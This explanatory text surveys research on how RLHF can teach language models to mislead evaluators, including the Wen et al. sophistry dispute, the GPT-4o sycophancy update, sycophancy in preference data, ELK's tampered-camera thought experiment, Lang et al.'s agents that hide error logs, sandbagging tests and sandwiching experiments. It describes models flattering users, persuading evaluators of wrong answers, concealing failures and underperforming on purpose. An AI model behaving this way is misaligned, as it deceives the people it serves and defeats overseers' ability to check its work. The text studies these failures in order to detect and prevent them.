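Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). During training on QuALITY, neither reward model received the story it was scoring arguments about, so it could reward plausibility but couldn't check the facts. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. Its main text doesn't, but a table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them.

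The policy also lacked information, because the code cut the passages from an average of 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough to answer the question. When they ran the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Such a policy can only be right about half the time, but it can still earn more reward by arguing more convincingly for its fixed answer.

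The programming experiment had milder versions of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became hard to read.

They then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

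Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing information, but another of their runs complicates that explanation. They kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts were therefore enough to remove the decline, even without the story. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, but a policy whose accuracy stays flat can still become more convincing. Detecting that requires human evaluators, and they did not repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three settings.

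Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They called the study a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a known weakness to study its effects. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they maintained that the effect on human evaluators was unintended. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, just as earlier debate experiments had withheld passages from human judges. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues also defended the shortened passages, saying that such cuts are common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

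The reply defends an experiment on weak rewards, but the paper had presented its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline". The human measurements still stand. People who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the policy had trained against a reward that could not check facts. It is unknown whether the effect would be nearly as large with properly informed reward models, and the one rerun suggests that it would be smaller. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the programs.

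The time limits also narrow the conclusions that can be drawn from the QuALITY result. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Wen and colleagues followed earlier studies in setting the limits, and they point out that much of the feedback developers rely on comes from people who spend about a minute on a response. But they did not vary the time allowed or the evaluators' skill. Since the correct answers came from people with no time limit, more time would presumably have prevented many of the errors. The policy had learned to mislead evaluators who were rushed, which is a weaker finding than that people could not have judged the answers at all.

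### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Users judge replies to their own questions and may have a stake in the answer. An update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, shows how such feedback can enter training.

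OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

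OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

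A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply two points above the honest one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training then amplifies that small lead as it would any consistent preference. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or the results of a training run without the new signal, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

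Before the release, the update had gone through the usual checks. It generally did well on fixed test sets, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

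The A/B test could not be an independent check on the new reward signal, because both measured what users liked. The other tests did not cover sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence about it that did not depend on user approval.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training and the model's standing instructions, and let users choose among several default personalities. In its later, more detailed account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional trial phase for volunteers and to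 give hands-on testing more weight. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, so the sycophancy tests are the measure here that could catch responses users are wrong to like.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

OpenAI's diagnosis fits earlier research on paid raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

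Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from those features. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

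No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but an effect of that size can still matter after optimisation. By the same calculation as in the worked example, if two responses start out equally probable and β = 0.1, one that wins 56% of comparisons against the other ends up about 11 times as probable.

When Sharma and colleagues selected responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2, sampling more responses increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. But the selected responses were less truthful than those chosen by the same reward model when its input included a user's explicit request for the truth. The reward model could therefore identify truthful responses better than it did with its ordinary input. Shapira and colleagues note that such studies often leave it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method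 or their interaction strengthens sycophancy.

In another test, people and reward models usually, but not always, preferred a reply that corrected a user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it. Wen and colleagues point out that the human part of this work used a model explicitly instructed to deceive. It therefore shows that people sometimes fall for sycophantic falsehoods, but not that ordinary training produces them.

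Agreeing with a user is often the right response, so measuring agreement alone doesn't show whether it was appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used an AI grader to sort each user's claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and to rate how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the human majority on whether agreement was inappropriate in 92% of 299 examples. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries.

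The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three data sets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Those voters are users choosing the response they like, while recruited annotators produced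 the other two data sets. The difference between user and annotator feedback that Chandna and colleagues stress may therefore be real, though the data sets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found pressure towards agreement outside human ratings. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows only that a badly chosen rubric can cause the problem.

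Including information about the user in the prompt had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally increased it. Better comparisons would not remove this effect by themselves, because it arises after training with the reward model is over.

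### Flattery, persuasion and intent

A flattering response matches what a user already believes or would like to hear. The QuALITY evaluators had given the model no opinion to match, so it had to persuade them with arguments. A test for sycophancy would have missed this persuasion, because such tests measure whether answers change with the user's stated view. Flattery can also earn reward without changing what a user believes, since a user may recognise it and still enjoy it enough to press the thumbs-up button.

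The two problems therefore need different measurements. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring flattery by asking questions with known answers while varying the user's stated position. It also recommends scoring agreement and correctness separately, since a response can be polite without endorsing a false premise. To measure persuasion, researchers need to measure how often evaluators accept wrong outputs, as Wen and colleagues did.

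Showing that a model intended to deceive requires further evidence about why it produced the output, such as evidence that it had the correct answer available and gave another to create a false belief. On QuALITY, the policy usually had too little of the passage to know the answer. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so convincing errors can accumulate without any plan to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it, but the term does not settle whether the model did. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update likewise concerns the balance of reward signals.

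In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of deception and sycophancy often read too much into a model's behaviour. They blame vague concepts, fragile data sets, weak experimental designs and too few interventions that test for causes.

Confusing intent with effect can also lead researchers to trust the wrong safeguard. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. The probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. An improved version did little better than guessing at detecting the RLHF policy's wrong programs.

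## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the whole passage, even if three minutes was too short to read it. People who evaluate AI agents often can't see everything the agent read or did. When ChatGPT searches the web, users see its reply but not the pages it read, and they can still press the thumbs-up button. A software agent may run hundreds of commands and then show only a short summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, expect this to become normal as agents take on more complex work. More time or skill does little to close this kind of judgement gap, because evaluators never see the facts that would decide their judgement.

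### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem as a thought experiment. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current footage and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate best.

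Some of these sequences stop the thief. Others replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the theft. The footage looks equally good in all these cases, and the search selects only for good footage. Many of the sequences are also too complicated for people to follow, so reading them doesn't reveal the trick.

The owner could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and his co-authors, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), think this is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also think it is dangerous to rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

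They propose using information the predictor already has. To forecast correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. They call this latent knowledge, meaning information that shapes a model's predictions but does not appear in them. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that information, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

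### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Developers could attach a second output, a "reporter", to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI system might run the vault and tamper with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. People label these cases, and the developers hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

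Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast footage would believe.

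The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Case | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Later: theft behind a tampered camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every training label, so training on those labels doesn't favour the honest one. Mistaken labels favour the human simulator. If tampering fools the labellers in 2% of the training cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 98%. The same is true of an ordinary reward model, since one that copied its raters perfectly would be a human simulator.

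It isn't obvious which reporter real training would produce. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, because they fear that methods suited to today's systems could fail quickly as systems improve. They treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. One counterexample is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the situation is.

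### Labels from a person who knows the trick

One of the builder's proposals is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A human simulator that imitates the observer would report that the diamond is safe, which contradicts the operator's label. The direct translator's answer would match the label, so training now favours it over this simulator.

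The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter detects the operator's trick and matches the labels again, but it still uses only human concepts. If the vault's AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter will output that the diamond is safe. Some of the operator's tricks might be so subtle that the predictor misses them too, but then the direct translator would also answer wrongly, so those cases can't distinguish the two reporters.

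AI assistants could teach the operator more science, which would let people label a wider range of tricks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Training a network to predict well may take far less computation than explaining to people everything the network has learned. A method that relied on those explanations could then need much more computation than the unsafe system, which would make it hard to adopt.

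### A penalty for complicated reporters

Another proposal keeps the labels unchanged and penalises complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator only needs a kind of dictionary that defines each human concept in the predictor's terms. If both fit the labels equally well, the penalty should select the direct translator.

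However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor calculates in terms of physical fields, the dictionary needs one set of definitions to get from fields to atoms, another from atoms to molecules and another from molecules to solid objects. Suppose it takes 100 pages to specify human reasoning and 30 pages to specify each layer of translation. The penalty then selects the direct translator when there are three layers (90 pages) and the human simulator when there are four (120 pages).

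Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the direct translator may be able to look up the answer, whereas the human simulator must reason from the footage each time. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that, with carefully chosen training questions, this advantage would be large enough for the penalty to favour the direct translator.

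The Alignment Research Center later invited outside proposals, and its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a strategy that compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. That would rule out a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also vary its answers according to some detail unrelated to the diamond. A 2024 paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

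These counterexamples show how a training method could fail but not how often it would, so a method with a known counterexample might still produce honest reporters in most real systems. Developers would have trouble finding out whether it did, because they can't check the answers in the cases that matter.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

The SmartVault's plans are the product of a search, but ordinary RLHF creates a similar incentive. Lang and colleagues prove this with a model of an evaluator who sees only part of what an agent does. Let s be the full sequence of events, O(s) what the evaluator sees of it, and G(s) its true return, meaning the total value of what happened. On seeing O(s), the evaluator gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The return that the evaluator believes occurred is then

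G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′

The evaluator's comparisons follow the same sigmoid rule as before, but with believed returns instead of true ones. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs up to a constant if the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Training then favours the policy with the highest average believed return. The model optimistically assumes that evaluators weigh every possibility correctly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do no better than this.

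Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds half the time. One version logs every result, including errors, so evaluators believe it succeeds half the time. Another version suppresses the log, so evaluators see nothing either way. If evaluators assume an 80% chance of success when they see no log, the two versions compare as follows.

| Agent | True success rate | Believed success rate |
|---|---|---|
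| Shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If a success is worth one point of reward, hiding errors earns an extra 0.3 points for work that is no better. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the trained model would hide errors about 20 times as often as it showed them if β = 0.1 and the starting model did both equally often.

Before training, the evaluators could have been right that silence meant success 80% of the time, because the agent rarely suppressed errors. Training makes suppression more common, so silence becomes weaker evidence of success. Evaluators who still rely on the 80% figure end up rewarding the agent for suppressing errors.

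The advantage disappears if evaluators know that the agent hides its errors. The log is empty every time and half of the installations succeed, so they infer a 50% chance of success from an empty log. Both versions then earn 0.5. The feedback no longer favours hiding errors, and it favours showing them only if evaluators also dislike the concealment itself.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that the average believed return equals the average true return if evaluators know exactly how the policy behaves and update their beliefs perfectly, but they call these conditions unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the policy that well could estimate its value without watching it.

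### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Partial observation can distort training by leading evaluators to overestimate or underestimate a policy's return. Lang and colleagues measure the average size of each error and compare the policy that RLHF selects with the optimal one.

**Deceptive inflation** means that evaluators overestimate the selected policy more than the best policy and also believe its return is higher, for example because it hides errors. **Overjustification** means that evaluators underestimate the selected policy less than the best policy, but its true return is lower because it gives up too much return to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Both definitions concern effects on the evaluator, so neither requires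 the model to intend anything.

When RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must have higher average overestimation than the best policy, lower average underestimation, or both. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals believed return minus true return. The selected policy has a believed return at least as high as the best policy's and a lower true return, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy.

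The same agent can fail in either way, depending on how suspicious its evaluators are. In one of the paper's simulated examples, an agent installs a driver, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package. Installing the package adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 because people dislike concealment. If the log shows only the driver, evaluators can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

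In the first case below, the package installs successfully 50% of the time, and evaluators think there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. In the second case, the package installs successfully 10% of the time, and evaluators think the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

| Policy | Case 1: true return | Case 1: believed return | Case 2: true return | Case 2: believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
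| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the package, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the package, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an example of deceptive inflation, the policy that hides errors has the highest believed return, although showing them is better. In the second, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but suspicious evaluators would assume that the agent was hiding a failure. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible. This overjustification loses 3.5 points.

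Evaluators who are suspicious enough do stop the agent from hiding errors. A visible failure leaves a total of −4, and a log that shows only the driver scores 1 − 6q, where q is the probability evaluators assign to the log hiding a failure. The agent therefore scores higher by hiding errors as long as q is below 5/6. In the simulations, the policy switched exactly at the predicted point. But when the package rarely installs, equally suspicious evaluators also penalize an agent that sensibly stopped, so general distrust can't replace knowing what happened.

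### Correcting feedback for mistaken beliefs

Developers who knew what evaluators believed could look for the true returns that explain the evaluators' choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, including the two in the table. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one reward function.

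The correction failed in the first case in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no comparison can show whether evaluators value the two differently. A reward function that strongly favoured successes with error-hiding switched on would fit all the feedback. An agent trained on it would hide errors even though the developers had modelled the evaluators' beliefs correctly.

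These simulations assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, which no person does. In the feature-based model of Lang and Forré, evaluators only need beliefs about features, such as whether code is valid or contains a vulnerability. To infer the true values from feedback, developers would need to know

- which features the evaluator cares about
- how far each feature is really present in any behaviour the AI system could produce
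- how far the evaluator believes each feature is present in what they see
- any limits on the values the evaluator might attach to the features, such as a rule that two of them are equal.

The feedback then becomes a set of equations, with the values of the features as the unknowns. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two blocks of code are both valid and both contain a vulnerability. The evaluator values validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −5, but the developers don't know this. The evaluator rates the first block −2 after noticing its vulnerability, but rates the second block 3 after missing the vulnerability there. Developers who know what the evaluator noticed can work out from the second rating that validity is worth 3, and then from the first that a vulnerability is worth −5. They can then correct the second block's score to −2.

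If the evaluator had never noticed a vulnerability, no rating would have depended on one, so any value for vulnerabilities would fit the feedback, even a positive one. In general, Lang and Forré prove that feedback is sufficient if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore make many mistakes, but they must recognise each important feature at least once.

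The second item on the list is the hardest to supply. Developers who already know that the code contains a vulnerability could tell the evaluator, so the method is useful only if the information exists in a form that a computer can use but people cannot easily read.

Lang and Forré want to use large pretrained models, which would have to supply this information and the features that the evaluator believes are present. Their looser model of the evaluator must be able to represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact model allows, and the feedback must still determine a single answer. A linear translation from the pretrained model's internal features to the evaluator's would meet the first condition if it translated both the facts and the beliefs correctly.

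The two conditions are in tension because a richer model is more likely to include the evaluator's real concepts but can also leave more explanations of the same feedback. Prior knowledge can help. In one of their examples, a robot hand presses a button on a small grid, and the evaluator can't see everything the hand does. Knowing that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation is enough to remove the remaining ambiguity.

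Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that small errors in the beliefs developers assume evaluators hold lead to only small errors in the inferred returns, as long as the correct beliefs would have left no ambiguity about those returns.

### Reading what a model knows

Correcting for beliefs therefore leads back to ARC's problem of extracting what a model knows about events that people can't see. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what information a model holds is to ask it in some form. After RLHF, the answers may reflect what evaluators like to hear.

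An early alternative was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It looks for truth in a model's internal activity without any human labels. The researchers turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no". They record the model's internal activity on both and train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). The training minimises

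[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

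Contrast-consistent search uses no human labels, so it has no labelling mistakes to copy, but it can find a human simulator as well as a direct translator because a deceived person's beliefs can also be consistent. A person fooled by the tampered camera would give "the diamond is in the vault" a 95% probability and its negation 5%. A probe that tracked these beliefs would have a loss of only 0.0025. Christiano and colleagues had earlier considered a broader consistency test, which looks for suspicious patterns across a reporter's answers about many situations, but objected that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent. Automated AI researchers have since tried consistency probes too.

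Jacob Steinhardt, one of Burns's co-authors, has proposed checking a model's behaviour by experiment. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out a plan by Transluce, a research organisation, to train an AI system that answers questions about another one, the "subject model". Researchers can change the subject model's prompts, fine-tune it or alter its internal activity, and then measure the effect on its outputs or on that activity, so reading the internals is only one of several measurements.

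A short Python program specifies each experiment. One tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The program generates 20 tasks of a given type and has the subject model do each task twice, once with the task labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. An AI judge rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program records a positive result.

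The oversight model would train on a large collection of such programs and their results. It would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. For instance, it could learn to suggest types of task on which the subject model is likely to sandbag. Later stages would use reinforcement learning on harder questions with verifiable answers. They would also teach the model to turn a question in ordinary language into a program, which people could then run themselves to check the answer.

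Because the plan gets its labels from running code, it avoids the main weakness of ARC's first training method. An oversight model that predicted a person's opinion would lose accuracy if that person wrongly expected the subject model to behave well. Steinhardt even says that the training data can never be "wrong".

That is true of the program's output, but the output may not measure what the researchers care about. In the sandbagging example, an AI judge decides which answers are skilful. If the judge gives high scores to confident mistakes, the program will record those scores and the oversight model will learn to predict them. The plan also depends on the hypothesis that such programs can express any well-defined question about a model. Sandbagging on coding tasks is fairly easy to test for in an experiment, but an objective that the model wouldn't admit to, another of Steinhardt's examples,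 is harder to test for because researchers must first decide what measurable behaviour would reveal it.

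## Non-experts supervising a model that knows more

Testing an oversight method requires someone who can check the answers it leads to. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed practising oversight on tasks that some people can check and others can't. People who can't check the task supervise an AI model, and people who can check it then judge how well the supervision worked. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the proposal into an experimental design in 2022 and ran a simplified version of it.

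### Three parties and two loops

One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A large language model has memorised far more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. It may be able to give good advice but not do so reliably. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training would try to make the model give only good advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would then evaluate the advice.

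The non-experts in such an experiment understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of what they lack but doesn't reliably apply it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does badly when simply asked to do the task. The experts can evaluate the model's work and try in good faith to do so. They give the non-experts no help, not even through existing written material.

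In the inner loop of the design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or their way of using it, until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use this comparison to improve the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

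A model may convince non-experts when it is wrong, and experts can reveal the mistake by checking its answers. Bowman and colleagues want methods that work on the first attempt without this check, because no expert could check a model that outperforms everyone.

### A fixed model and an answer key

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design to make a first experiment practical by keeping the model fixed. Participants could talk to it but couldn't inspect its internal activity or train it further, which excludes many oversight methods. They argue that a success would still be nearly as informative, since developers could probably train the model later on the answers people reached with its help.

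They also chose multiple-choice questions, which let an answer key replace the experts. The key shows how many answers are right, but not how well the model could have done under expert supervision.

### What the non-experts could try

The design suits any method for using or training a model that is more capable than its operators but not reliably aligned. Bowman and colleagues list four kinds:

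- In plain interaction, people question the model in a chat, test its answers for consistency and draw their own conclusions.
- In debate, a model argues for and against a proposed answer, and a person uses the arguments to choose.
- In market-making, a model keeps producing the arguments that would most change a person's predicted judgement.
- In critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling, people train a model with help from an assistant that raises relevant considerations, and they train the assistant in the same way.

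Their own experiment tested only plain interaction.

Market-making, proposed in Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), uses two models. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability that a person will answer "yes" at the end of the process. The adversary then writes the argument that would move the person's view furthest from that estimate. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate, and the cycle repeats until the estimate stops changing. Developers then discard the adversary and question the predictor.

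Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can influence the event being bet on. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs 60 cents. A trader who can raise the probability of "yes" to 90% buys these shares and expects to gain 50 cents per dollar spent. A trader who can lower it to 30% buys "no" shares at 40 cents, which are then worth 70 cents on average, and expects to gain 75 cents per dollar. Any argument that moves the probability is profitable, so a stable price suggests that no such argument is left.

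However, a stable price only predicts what a person would believe after hearing every argument, and people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Hubinger acknowledges this problem and hopes that the adversary can expose lies by cross-examining the earlier version of itself that told them. The adversary must also optimize only its reward for the current step, or it could earn more by releasing information in small pieces. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market-making to systems of several language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

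### The experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions for school, university and professional students, and many require specialised knowledge. QuALITY is a reading test that Wen and colleagues also used later. Its stories each take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. The participants answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers excluded one participant from each task for doing too well without the model.

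The researchers also tested the model by itself. In the condition where it did best, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a reward model picked the best attempt, and the model used that attempt to answer. On MMLU, it also saw five sample questions with their answers.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Majority vote of people alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
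| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Individuals with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (estimate) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, individuals using the model scored about ten points higher than the model did in its best condition. On MMLU they closed 9.8 of the 24.4 points between that condition and the expert estimate, or about 40%. On QuALITY they closed 9.9 of 26.6 points, or about 37%. These shares are rough because the MMLU estimate is a hypothesised score for a committee of experts, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who worked without the time limit.

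The majority votes, weighted by participants' confidence, closed 51% of the gap on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points for people working alone and 9.2 for people with the model. On MMLU, it added 8.8 points for people alone but only 2.6 for people with the model. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, so participants on MMLU may have shared mistakes because they consulted the same model.

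### Confident and wrong

The model made participants much more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. On QuALITY, their confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%.

Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error. They sorted the answers into five groups by stated confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences. On MMLU, the error was 6 points for individuals alone, 12 for individuals with the model, and 18 for the majority vote with the model. On QuALITY, the errors were 17, 7 and 11 points, in the same order.

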